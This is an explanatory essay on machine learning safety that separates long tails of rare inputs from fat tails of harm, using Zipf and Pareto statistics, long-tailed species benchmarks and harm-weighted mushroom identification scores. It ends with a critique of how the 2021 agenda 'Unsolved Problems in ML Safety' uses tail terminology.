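# Long tails of rare inputs and fat tails of harm in machine learning safety

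## Two different things called a tail

Machine learning systems learn from examples, and some kinds of examples are much more common than others. A collection of wildlife photographs may include thousands of pigeons and only four photographs of a nocturnal frog. Driving logs mostly record dry roads and light traffic. Researchers use the term *long tail* for the many categories or situations that each appear rarely in the data. *Fat tail* sounds similar, but risk analysts use it for a pattern of losses in which most events do little damage and a few do so much that they can outweigh all the others combined.

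People who work on AI safety worry about both the long tail of rare inputs and the fat tail of harm, and sometimes discuss them together, as an influential 2021 research agenda does with stop signs and financial crises. The long tail concerns how often a kind of input occurs, while the fat tail concerns how much damage an event does. A model tends to do worse on inputs that were rare in its training data, and some failures could do enormous harm. Rare inputs do sometimes cause catastrophes, but the fact that both are rare is not enough to show that catastrophes will come from rare inputs.

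### Categories in order of frequency

Take a collection of photographs in ten categories and line the categories up from the most common to the rarest. Zipf's law, which bears the name of the linguist George Zipf and his work on word counts, is the pattern in which frequency falls roughly as a power of rank:

frequency of the i-th category = C / i^θ

With θ equal to 1, the second category is half as large as the first, the third is a third as large, and so on. If the first holds 2,520 photographs, the rest hold 1,260, 840, 630, 504, 420, 360, 315, 280 and 252, for a total of 7,381. The top category has 34 per cent of the photographs. None of the last seven reaches 9 per cent, but together they have 37 per cent. The combined share of the rare categories grows with the number of categories. Under the same law with 1,000 categories, the ten most common account for 39 per cent of the collection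 and the other 990 account for 61 per cent, though none of those 990 exceeds 1.3 per cent.

The name, at least in its popular use, comes from retail. In October 2004 the magazine *Wired* published *The Long Tail*, an article by the journalist Chris Anderson about what happens to sales when shelf space costs nothing. Anderson found the pattern in the monthly figures of Rhapsody, a music streaming service with more than 735,000 tracks. An average record shop stocked about 40,000 tracks that would eventually sell. Rhapsody's listeners played each of its top 400,000 at least once a month. Amazon made more than half of its book sales outside its top 130,000 titles, the number an average Barnes & Noble carried, and Netflix made a fifth of its rentals outside its top 3,000.

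Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School later tested the idea on more than 32 million Rhapsody plays. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale*, she found that the top 10 per cent of titles took 78 per cent of plays and the top 1 per cent took 32 per cent. This counts against the more excited forecasts about the end of the hit. But the tail's apparent size depends a good deal on the cutoff, and the result fits well enough with Anderson's observation that Rhapsody streamed more music from outside its top 10,000 tracks than from within it. If the catalogue had grown to around a million titles, the top 1 per cent was about 10,000 of them, and the rest took about two thirds of plays.

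Anderson notes that an obscure track, once sold, brings in the same margin as a hit. Each item in the tail sells little, but the tail adds up to a market because there are so many items and every sale counts the same.

Machine learning adopted this picture, with classes in place of songs. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which class frequencies fall off rapidly, so that a few "head" classes hold most of the samples and many "tail" classes hold few each. The curve does not have to follow Zipf's law. In Yuan's image collection, class sizes decay exponentially from 500 pictures to 5, shrinking by about 4.5 per cent at each step. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) applies the term to ready-made functions that programmers call from their code, with common functions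 such as List.add in the head and functions specific to one library in the tail.

Rare groups can also occur within a class. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations and considers data in which their frequencies are long-tailed. In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation with frequency around 1/n will contribute about one example. Together, such subpopulations make up enough of the data that ignoring them substantially reduces a learner's accuracy on new data. As in Anderson's article, the tail matters because of its combined size, and the analysis includes no measure of damage.

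### Events in order of size

A tail can also belong to a quantity that varies from case to case, with no categories involved. Human height varies little. In his review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist Newman notes that the tallest and shortest adult men on record measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For American towns and cities, the ratio of largest to smallest population is at least 150,000.

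Height has a thin tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls very quickly as the value grows. The normal distribution, or bell curve, fits heights fairly well. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the chance that a normally distributed value is more than three standard deviations above the average as about 1 in 740, and more than six as about 1 in a billion, so doubling the distance cuts the chance by a factor of more than a million.

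In the standard fat-tailed case, the Pareto distribution, the chance falls only as a power of the size:

chance of a loss above x = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss the formula covers and a is the *tail exponent*. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. Suppose every loss is at least $1 million and a is 1.2. About one loss in 16 exceeds $10 million, one in 250 exceeds $100 million, and one in 4,000 exceeds $1 billion. At any size, a tenfold increase divides the probability by about 16, and a doubling divides it by only 2.3. The average loss is $6 million. Losses above $100 million make up 0.4 per cent of events but 40 per cent of the expected total loss.

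Pareto distributions are one kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential as x grows. Most familiar examples belong to a narrower class with a property Wierman calls the catastrophe principle, which says that if a sum of many independent draws is enormous, the most likely explanation is that one draw was enormous. Formally, the chance that n draws sum to more than t approaches n times the chance that a single draw exceeds t, as t grows.

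Taleb illustrates the contrast with pairs of strangers. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall, but if they have a combined wealth of $36 million, one most likely has nearly all of it and the other has about a thousand dollars.

When the tail exponent is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite. Newman's estimates put three real quantities in that range. The exponent is about 0.8 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved, about 0.83 for solar flares, and about 0.94 for the number of Americans who share a family name. City populations, at 1.3, and the largest American fortunes, at 1.09, are just above 1. (Newman's review gives exponents for the probability density, which are one higher than the tail exponents used here.)

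The true mean number of deaths in a war is finite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Newman makes the same point about forest fires, which cannot outgrow the forest. In practice, an infinite mean in the fitted distribution warns that the next large war may change the average of past wars so much that the average is no guide to future ones. The exponents also need care, because a lognormal distribution, which arises from multiplying many random factors together, can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude, and many data sets span no more than that.

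### Larger events, not more of them

In Taleb's account, fatter tails make black swans more consequential, not more frequent. Black swans are his term for events that nobody expects, that have extreme impact and that people explain away afterwards. Fattening the tails of a normal distribution raises the share of outcomes within one standard deviation of the average, from 68 per cent to between 75 and 95 per cent for tails like those of financial markets. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the extra weight in the middle and at the far ends has to come from the regions between them.

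The table shows the trade-off by comparing the normal distribution with a standard fat-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom (tail exponent 3). Both are scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Distance from the average | Normal, per 10,000 draws | Fat-tailed, per 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1 standard deviation | 3,173 | 1,817 |
| more than 2 | 455 | 405 |
| more than 3 | 27 | 138 |
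| more than 5 | fewer than 0.01 | 32 |

Taleb's slogan needs some explanation. Under the fat-tailed distribution, very large deviations become more likely, going from almost none to 32 in the last row. But deviations of all sizes, counted together, become less common, so a person has quieter days with an occasional one that is far worse.

With a long tail of inputs, by contrast, a system often meets inputs that are individually rare. In the collection of 1,000 categories, six in ten photographs come from outside the ten most common categories. A report that a system keeps running into unfamiliar situations describes a long tail, but is not evidence of how large the worst loss could be.

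### Opposite ends of one curve

Some of the confusion arises because Zipf's law and the Pareto distribution are the same relation with the axes exchanged. Newman explains the equivalence in an appendix. A word's rank by frequency is the number of words at least as frequent as it is, so ranking items by size also counts how many are at least as large as each one. If frequency falls as rank to the power minus θ, the number of categories with more than x members falls as x to the power minus 1/θ, so the tail exponent of category size is 1/θ.

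Of the ten categories, one has at least 2,520 photographs, two have at least 1,260, and four have at least 630. Halving the threshold doubles the number of categories that meet it, so the tail exponent is 1.

In this collection, the statistician's heavy upper tail consists of the few very large categories, the largest of which has 2,520 photographs. Machine learning researchers call these common categories the head. The rare categories, which they call the tail, are the small values that make up the bulk of the statistician's distribution. A Zipfian collection therefore has a very fat tail in the number of photographs per category, but that tail contains the most common categories.

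Mahanti, Carlsson and colleagues point out in *A Tale of the Tails*, a tutorial on internet measurements, that long tails and heavy tails "refer to two different ends of the distribution", and that people often forget this. They add that probability theorists also use "long-tailed" for a subclass of heavy-tailed distributions. Adamic shows in *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto* that the terms "Zipf", "power law" and "Pareto" can all refer to the same thing, and that authors use them sometimes for ranked data and sometimes for unranked data.

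Careful writers therefore use the same words for opposite things. Newman uses "long tail" for the few enormous cities at the right of a histogram, which in Anderson's terms would be the hits. Downey (2023), in *Taming Black Swans*, calls earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes "long-tailed", meaning that their magnitudes can be extreme. Taleb avoids both "heavy tails" and "long tails" as ambiguous. The simplest remedy is to keep *long tail* for inputs and *fat tail* for losses, and to translate when an author uses the terms differently.

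### Frequency, error rate and harm

A short piece of accounting keeps the quantities apart. Sort everything a system might meet into input types. Then:

expected harm = sum over input types of (frequency × error rate × harm per error)

Frequency is how often the type appears, error rate is how often the system gets it wrong when it appears, and harm per error is the average damage from one such mistake. Yuan writes the loss that a classifier minimises in training in nearly this form, as each class's share of the data times the average loss on that class. Splitting that average loss into error rate and harm per error gives all three factors. The usual score in classification, 0-1 loss, ignores differences in harm because it counts every error as 1 and every correct answer as 0, just as Anderson treats every sale as having the same margin.

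A rare type has a low frequency, the first factor, by definition. Rarity often raises the second factor, the error rate. As *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* explains, training reduces the average error over the whole data set, which favours common items, and rare items also have fewer examples to learn from. In Yuan's image collection, the smallest class is absent from about 94 per cent of the 128-image batches used for each step of ordinary training. Rarity by itself gives no information about the third factor, the harm an error causes. If a model mistakes a frog for a toad, the harm depends on what somebody does with the answer.

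Suppose a system errs 1 per cent of the time on a very common input, and always errs on an input a million times rarer. Mistakes on the common input still outnumber mistakes on the rare one by 10,000 to 1. For the rare input to contribute as much expected harm as the common one, each mistake on it must do 10,000 times the damage. That may well be true in a given case, but it requires evidence.

Rare types can also cause most of the harm because there are so many of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 categories, if the error rate is 1 per cent on the ten most common and 30 per cent on the others, about 98 per cent of all errors come from outside the top ten. If every error is equally harmful, these errors also cause about 98 per cent of the harm. This is a serious engineering problem, but the harm has no fat tail, because no single error is worse than any other.

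Losses can also be fat-tailed when no category of input is rare. Harm per error is an average, and the damage from individual mistakes on one common input may follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. The sum also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If a thousand copies of a system each fail on one day in a thousand, they average one failure a day, whether they fail independently or all on the same day. But if a common cause makes them all fail at once, the largest event is a thousand times bigger.

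*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that a safety measure should relate how severe a behaviour is to how likely it is across the prompts users send. This requires separate numbers for severity and probability, and the word "tail" doesn't specify either one.

### When an argument conflates the two

Readers can handle words with two senses, so using "tail" for both quantities is not a mistake in itself. An argument conflates the two tails only when it does three things: it uses one word for both, draws a conclusion about severity from a premise about rarity, and supplies no *linking premise*, a claim that connects how rare an input is with how much harm follows.

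Someone who argues that self-driving cars face catastrophic tail risks because traffic situations have a long tail has conflated the two meanings of "tail". The two stay separate in the argument that doctors rarely see a certain disease, that they therefore tend to miss it, and that it kills within a day without treatment. The last claim states how severe the harm is, and one can check it.

Several passages that mention rarity and severity together pass this test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses "tail risks" for behaviours that are both severe and rare, but it stipulates both properties and infers neither from the other. *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* (2026) describes its tail diseases as "rare but clinically critical". It selects them mainly by how many cases each diagnosis has in the training data, generally assigning the less frequent half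 of the diagnoses to the tail, with some exceptions for diseases that medical references list as rare. Clinical importance is not part of the formula, so the claim about severity is unsupported. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than inferring severity from the case counts. Yuan's remark that tail classes are often the most important ones in practice is similar. It may be true of medical diagnosis or fraud, but it does not follow from their being tail classes.

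There are good premises for linking rarity to severity. Newman describes a model by Carlson and Doyle in which a forester plants trees in blocks separated by firebreaks. Firebreaks take up land that could grow timber, so the plan with the best yield has small blocks where fires start often and large blocks where they seldom start. Fires in the large blocks are therefore rarer but burn more trees, and the fire sizes roughly follow a power law. If the forester had spaced the firebreaks evenly, fires would be just as rare in those areas but no larger than elsewhere. An argument from rare inputs to extreme harm in a machine learning system needs a similar mechanism and evidence that it operates in that system.

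## Image collections with many rare species

Photographs of wild plants and animals are one of the clearest examples of a long tail of inputs. The class sizes are public, and researchers have competed for nearly a decade to recognise the rare species better. This competition has little to do with harm, so anyone who argues from these rare species to extreme harm has to add a premise linking the two, and that premise is easy to identify.

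### Where the rare classes come from

iNaturalist is a website where amateur naturalists post photographs of living things and help one another name them. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) turned its archive into a benchmark in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*. Most image collections of the time were nearly even. In ImageNet, the standard collection of 1,000 kinds of object, the largest class had 1.78 times as many training images as the smallest. In the iNaturalist collection the ratio was 435, and the most common 1 per cent of classes held over 16 per cent of the images. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) reports a similar shape for birds that members of the eBird site photographed around the world and for street trees in Pasadena, and concludes that "the world is long-tailed". This is a statement about how many examples each species has.

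The benchmark has a shorter tail than the archive it was drawn from. The archive had 54,000 classes, more than 19,000 of them with only one observation. Van Horn and colleagues kept only the 5,089 classes that at least 20 different people had photographed, so that they would have enough pictures for both training and testing.

Researchers now mostly use the 2018 edition. *CUE* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 8,142 species and 437,500 training images, with 1,000 images in the largest class and 2 in the smallest.

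ImageNet-LT has an artificial tail. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) created the dataset in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* by sampling about a tenth of ImageNet so that class sizes followed a Pareto distribution. It contains 115,800 images in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 images per class. Classes in the tail are rare because the researchers removed most of their images, so their rarity carries no information about the objects pictured.

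Liu and colleagues also report accuracy separately for three groups of classes, as later papers do. Many-shot classes have more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20.

The test images, unlike the training images, are spread evenly across classes. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023), ImageNet-LT has 50 test images for every class, and the iNaturalist test set is also balanced. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that every class is equally likely at test time and that the images within each class have the same distribution as in training.

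### Methods for learning rare classes

A class with only five photographs is hard to learn partly because the photographs are likely to share features that have nothing to do with the object. Wan and colleagues give the example of speedboats, which a model learns to recognise partly by the sea behind them. They trained one model on a balanced version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and another on a long-tailed version, then compared which parts of each picture the two models relied on. The models relied on largely the same parts for common classes, but for rare classes the model trained on the long-tailed version relied on different parts, which the researchers infer were often in the background.

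The oldest remedy is resampling, which shows the model rare classes more often during training. The smallest class in ImageNet-LT has five photographs, and each would have to appear 256 times as often for the class to match the largest. Every repeat would also show the same background, such as the sea behind a speedboat. Reweighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies the penalty for mistakes on rare classes.

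A third method, logit adjustment, corrects the model's outputs for the bias towards common classes that uneven data produces. The correction, which Zhang and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, is

adjusted score of a class = score − τ × log(the class's share of the training data)

With τ equal to 1, this amounts to dividing each class's predicted probability by its share of the training images. Suppose that, for one picture, a model assigns a class with 1,280 training images 20 times the probability it assigns a class with 5. The common class has 256 times as many training images, so after the division the rare class scores about 13 times higher. In practice, researchers often build the shift into the training loss instead of applying it afterwards.

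In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) compared these corrections on a single model. They started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images paired with text, and adjusted only a small fraction of its parameters. The table gives the percentage of test images that the model classified correctly.

| Collection | Training loss | All | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | plain | 72.1 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
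| ImageNet-LT | reweighted by class | 76.8 | 82.2 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet-LT | logit-adjusted | 78.3 | 81.0 | 77.5 | 73.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | plain | 74.7 | 82.8 | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | reweighted by class | 78.6 | 73.5 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | logit-adjusted | 80.5 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

On ImageNet-LT, logit adjustment lowers accuracy by 5 points on the common classes and raises it by 30 points on the rare ones. On iNaturalist, rarer species have higher error rates under the plain loss, but logit adjustment reverses the order, and the rarest species have the highest accuracy. So rarity in the training data does not always mean a higher error rate.

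The largest improvement on ImageNet-LT came from pretrained models. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the best model trained only on ImageNet-LT reached 60.9 per cent accuracy overall and 41.0 per cent on few-shot classes. CLIP, without any training on ImageNet-LT, scored 67.9 per cent overall and 67.2 per cent on few-shot classes. A kind of object with five photographs in ImageNet-LT may well have had thousands in CLIP's training data, and so been rare only in the smaller collection. CLIP lost much of its advantage on few-shot classes when Shi and colleagues retrained all of its parameters, with accuracy on those classes falling to 51.9 per cent.

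Pretraining helps less with images of species. The best iNaturalist result in *LIFT+* is 82.1 per cent, from a model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best model without pretraining. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) attributes the smaller gain to the fine distinctions between more than 8,000 species.

In 2026, *CUE* added extra labels for related classes during training, because a fine-tuned model tends to mistake rare classes for similar ones. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, it scores 82.0 per cent on few-shot classes and 85.7 per cent on many-shot classes, compared with 74.3 and 84.6 per cent for the earlier version of Shi and colleagues' method.

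Accuracy on rare classes is lower for other kinds of image. When Chen and Su fine-tuned CLIP on chest X-rays with the plain loss, its accuracy on the few-shot classes was zero. Logit adjustment raised it to 11 per cent. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained a model that correctly identifies the animal in 99.40 per cent of test pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On pictures from very different settings, they report a "catastrophic predictive breakdown" for the rare classes. "Catastrophic" describes the accuracy here. The consequence is a wrong species name in a wildlife survey, and how much that matters depends on what the survey is for.

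### What a wrong answer can cost

Nearly all of these scores use 0-1 loss, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. A fat tail requires a wide range of possible losses, so 0-1 loss cannot have one, however many rare species the collection contains.

Averaging over classes changes how much each class counts, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. The balanced iNaturalist score gives equal weight to each of 8,142 species, so a classifier that always gets one species wrong and all the others right scores 99.988 per cent. The score is the same whether the misidentified species is a moss or a deadly mushroom.

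The two averages can still favour different models. Chen and Su left their medical test sets in natural proportions, so they could report both. On ISIC, a collection of skin images, logit adjustment raised the average accuracy per class from 62.2 to 72.4 per cent but lowered the share of all images classified correctly from 79.9 to 71.1 per cent. Neither average shows which diagnoses the extra mistakes fall on or what happens to those patients, which a clinic choosing between the two models would want to know.

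### A beetle and two mushrooms

A few benchmarks do weight mistakes by the harm they could cause. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) built *FungiTastic* from twenty years of records of Danish fungi, with many species that appear only a handful of times. They point out that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the reverse error at worst leaves the forager with no mushrooms. One of their scores therefore assigns a penalty of 100 to the first error and 1 to the second, with no penalty for confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones.

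The following invented example applies those costs to an app that identifies whatever its users photograph. In it, the app mistakes one harmless beetle for another.

| Species in the photograph | Photographs | Error rate | Errors | Cost per error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare beetle, given another beetle's name | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Common edible mushroom, called poisonous | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
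| Deadly mushroom, called edible | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

The edible mushroom has the most errors. A balanced score measures the error rate per class, which is highest for the beetle. The deadly mushroom has the fewest errors and ties for the lowest error rate, but it accounts for ten elevenths of the harm.

A species' frequency and the harm from each error can vary independently. If the deadly mushroom became as common as the edible one, with 10,000 photographs, the app would make 200 deadly errors. If it became as rare as the beetle, the app would make 2. Each error would still cause 100 units of harm, so the totals would be 20,000 and 200. If the frequencies stayed the same but the mushroom caused only a stomach ache, with a harm of 5 per error, the total for its row would fall from 2,000 to 100. If the harm per error were 10,000, the total would rise to 200,000. The app's overall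 accuracy (97.6 per cent) and class-balanced accuracy (82 per cent) are the same for all three levels of harm per error.

The penalty of 100 is a lenient convention. An app that minimised the average penalty would call a mushroom edible whenever the chance that it was poisonous fell below 1 in 101, and few people would eat a mushroom at that risk. The poisonous group is also broad, because Picek and colleagues count every inedible species as poisonous. A penalty of 100 may be tolerable as an average over the group, but it is far too low for the species that kill.

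Weighting errors by harm, even roughly, can change which system ranks best. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas) describes a contest that ranked entries by plain error, by the 100-to-1 poison penalty and by the sum of the two. A different team won each ranking. The team with the lowest poison penalty, 0.072 per observation, came fifth on plain error, with 37.7 per cent of its answers wrong. The runner-up on plain error was wrong 26.9 per cent of the time but had more than five times the poison penalty. (Teams could enter a different model in each ranking, so these figures may not describe one system.) The winner on the combined score had added a rule against naming an edible species when there was a significant chance that the specimen was poisonous.

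The next year's contest, described in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* by Janouskova, Matas and Picek, focused on rare species and dropped the penalty for mistakes involving poisonous ones. Entries had to recognise fungi from one to four training observations per species. A simple baseline was right 40 per cent of the time for species with four observations and 13 per cent for species with one, so scarcity clearly raised the error rate. The winner placed the right species among its top five guesses 78.9 per cent of the time, a score that did not depend on whether the other guesses were edible. Together, the two contests measured the effects of rarity and poison, but neither measured whether rarer fungi do more harm.

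People use apps to identify dangerous species, and the apps make mistakes. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, judges mushroom apps too inaccurate for safe use and cites a warning from the French food safety agency ANSES against eating any mushroom identified only by an app. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management of Snakebite Envenoming* reports a trial of one snake identification app on 24 photographs. The app named the snake correctly in 2, found no snake in 5, gave the wrong venomous species in 7, and called the snake nonvenomous in 10. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications ability to identify herbaceous plants* cites a test on 17 toxic plants in which PlantSnap recognised one and PlantNet recognised eight.

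These small tests on photographs show that error rates on dangerous species can be very high, but they do not count injuries. They also don't suggest that rarity caused the errors. In the plant study, no app consistently identified foxglove, a common wildflower.

### If harm grew with rarity

Rare species might still be more dangerous on average, and then a long tail of species could produce a fat tail of losses. How quickly harm would have to grow is a matter of a few lines of algebra. The derivation is the author's own and makes three assumptions:

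- The frequency of the i-th most common species is proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1. This is Zipf's law again, with s in place of θ.
- The error rate is the same for every species.
- The harm from an error on a species is proportional to its frequency to the power −b, with b greater than 0. A larger b means that harm grows faster as species get rarer.

The first and third assumptions together make harm proportional to i^(s×b). An error therefore does more than x harm when the species ranks beyond roughly x^(1/(s×b)). The share of photographs that show species beyond rank n falls as n^(−(s−1)), and with a constant error rate the share of errors falls the same way. Putting that rank in place of n gives

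chance that an error does harm above x ∝ x^(−(s−1)/(s×b))

so the tail exponent of harm is a = (s − 1) / (s × b).

If s = 2 and b = 1, halving a species' frequency doubles the harm of an error on it, and the exponent is 0.5. Every species then contributes the same amount to the average harm, because lower frequency and greater harm cancel exactly. With an endless list of species, these equal contributions add up to an infinite average. If an error on the most common species does 1 unit of harm, about 0.6 per cent of errors do more than 10,000 units, and 0.06 per cent do more than a million.

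With s = 2 and b = 0.25, halving the frequency raises the harm by only 19 per cent, and the tail exponent of harm is now 2. About 0.6 per cent of errors again come from species beyond the hundredth, but each does more than 10 units of harm instead of more than 10,000. The mean harm per error is about 1.6 units, and for s = 2 it stays finite until b reaches 0.5.

Real lists of species are finite. If the list stops at 8,142 species, the average harm with b = 1 is about 4,950 units, and it doubles whenever the number of species doubles. With b = 0.25, the average stays close to 1.6 units however long the list grows. Error rates can rise with rarity, but they cannot exceed 1, and once they level off, the exponent is the same as with a constant error rate.

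The first assumption fits the benchmarks poorly. With s = 2, the most common 1 per cent of the 5,089 classes in the 2017 collection would hold about 99 per cent of the images, but they actually hold 16 per cent. In the 2018 edition the largest class is 500 times the size of the smallest, so even with b = 1 the harm from one error would vary by a factor of 500 at most. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that research on long-tailed images usually deals with ratios below 1,000. The imbalance in nature may be greater, because the 2017 collection left out many species that are rarely photographed.

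The balanced score corresponds to b = 1 when photographs reach a system in the same proportions as its training data. Averaging accuracy over species is then equivalent to weighting each mistake in inverse proportion to the species' frequency. On iNaturalist 2018, a mistake on a species with two images weighs 500 times as much as a mistake on one with 1,000. Researchers use this weighting so that rare classes still affect the results, but it does not measure harm.

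Estimating b for mushrooms would require comparing the harm per misidentification with how often each species turns up. Misidentifying a rare species could be more harmful, because doctors may be slower to recognise an unfamiliar poison. It could also be less harmful, because people seldom find much of a rare mushroom and so may eat less of it.

If harm is bounded, its distribution has no fat tail for any s and b. One misidentified mushroom can poison the people who share a meal, and no error has a cost above 100 in *FungiTastic*.

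If harm is unrelated to rarity, an error on a rare species is as likely to do more than x harm as an error on a common one. The probability across all errors is therefore the same however the photographs are divided among species. The losses can still be fat-tailed, but only if harm per error already was, and their tail exponent is the same whether the collection has three species or 8,142.

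## A research agenda that joins stop signs to financial crises

Unlike researchers improving a species benchmark, anyone who writes a safety agenda has to decide which mistakes are dangerous, because the agenda is meant to tell people which failures to work on first. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, is such an agenda. It was written for machine learning researchers in general, most of whom did not work on safety.

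"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides the field into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (noticing them), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and external safety (dealing with dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks). The part on robustness opens with about a page on "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". That section applies the phrase "long tail" to an automated trading crash, odd-looking stop signs, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

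### One phrase for several quantities

Hendrycks and colleagues don't define their tail terms on that page, so readers have to work out the meaning from each sentence.

| Wording | What it describes | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| "tail risks", in the title and first sentence | nothing specific | unclear |
| "long tail events" | the Flash Crash of 2010 | size of a loss |
| "long tails", "long tailed" | the many forms of stop sign | frequency of an input |
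| "long tail events" that are "extremely impactful" | the same stop signs | frequency of an input, with severity added |
| "long tail road scenarios" | unusual situations in traffic | frequency of an input |
| "tail events", "long-tail robustness" | environments more complex than roads | unclear |
| "long tail events" again | the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 | frequency and severity of a harmful event |
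| "long tail events outside prior experience", "Black Swan events" | whatever a system has not met before | novelty |
| "long tail events", in the advice on benchmarks | test cases for models | mostly frequency of an input |
| "Black Swans, long tails, and structurally novel events" | what future systems should withstand | three separate items, none defined |

The stop signs have a long tail in the usual machine learning sense. Most stand upright on a post, and the others take many different forms, each uncommon. The Flash Crash and the 2008 crisis are extreme values in a distribution of losses. When Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "settings dominated by rare events", they could mean that unusual inputs make up most of the inputs a system receives, or that a few events cause most of the harm.

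They also borrow a term from the study of fat tails. They advise that benchmarks favour "wild" shifts in the data over "mild" ones, citing a book on markets by Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson. Mandelbrot used "wild" for randomness in which a single extreme value can outweigh all the rest. In the agenda, a wild shift is one that causes a large drop in accuracy, so the word now describes how often a model is wrong.

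### The claim that unusual stop signs are "extremely impactful"

Most of the page passes the test for conflation because it does not base conclusions about severity on rarity alone. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the Flash Crash erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes, and they attribute the crash to a feedback loop among automated traders. The 2008 crisis and COVID-19 were both rare and enormously harmful, and the researchers do not infer either fact from the other.

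The stop signs are harder to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues write that these events, although rare, are "extremely impactful", and they cite Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. They state the severity as a separate fact rather than inferring it from rarity, but it still needs evidence, which Taleb's book does not supply. Taleb works out what follows when losses have a fat tail, and showing that losses at stop signs have one would take evidence about traffic.

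They give better support two sentences earlier, where they address severity by pointing out that an error on a stop sign can cause a fatal crash. But the danger comes from the crossing traffic, which is the same whether the sign is upright or tilted. The possible harm is also fairly limited, because a crash at a junction can only hurt the people near it. At an assumed $10 million per death, it would take 100,000 deaths to match the trillion dollars of the Flash Crash.

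The list of examples also mixes two kinds of error. Some signs are tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a car that misses one may drive into crossing traffic. Others are on a shirt, on the side of a bus, on an open gate or raised toll barrier, or held upside down by a traffic officer. A car should ignore all of these. Stopping for one can cause a rear-end collision but more often causes a delay.

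Rare signs can account for most of the harm. Suppose a fleet passes a million ordinary stop signs and misses one in 100,000, which makes 10 misses. It also passes 1,000 tilted or hidden signs and misses one in 50, which makes 20. It sees another 1,000 signs on shirts and buses and stops for 100 of them. If a missed sign does 1 unit of harm on average and a needless stop does 0.01, the three groups cause 10, 20 and 1 units of harm. The tilted and hidden signs are about 0.1 per cent of all signs but cause about two thirds of the harm, entirely because the error rate on them is 2,000 times higher than on ordinary signs. These invented figures support the agenda's practical advice to work on unusual signs, but they give no reason to call any single error extreme.

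The double meaning causes a bigger problem in the agenda's next paragraph. Hendrycks and colleagues write that long-tail robustness requires more than human-level robustness, because even groups of people coped badly with the 2008 crisis and COVID-19. This is a fair point about financial crises and pandemics, but it does not apply to stop signs, since nearly any driver understands an officer holding one upside down. A car that read unusual signs as well as an attentive person would solve most of the problem they describe. They have used evidence about enormous losses to set the standard for handling rare inputs, and they repeat the idea when they advise building benchmarks from events that are "challenging even for humans".

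In the same paragraph, the authors also predict that future systems will work in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops, and that this will lead to more extreme events. They cite Michael Mitzenmacher's history of the processes that generate power-law and lognormal distributions. Connection is a plausible source of fat tails because it lets one failure set off others. But the first failure can be a common one, so connection doesn't link rare inputs to extreme harm.

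In a footnote to their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues separate how common a hazard is from how much harm it does. They describe risk as a hazard's prevalence, multiplied by people's exposure to it, multiplied by its harmful effect. Their example is a wet floor. A fan dries it sooner, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a fall hurts a young adult less than an elderly person. A few paragraphs later, they define long tails as hazards that are "unusual or extreme events from a long tail distribution", so an event can qualify by rarity alone or by size alone.

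### From the agenda to a course and a textbook

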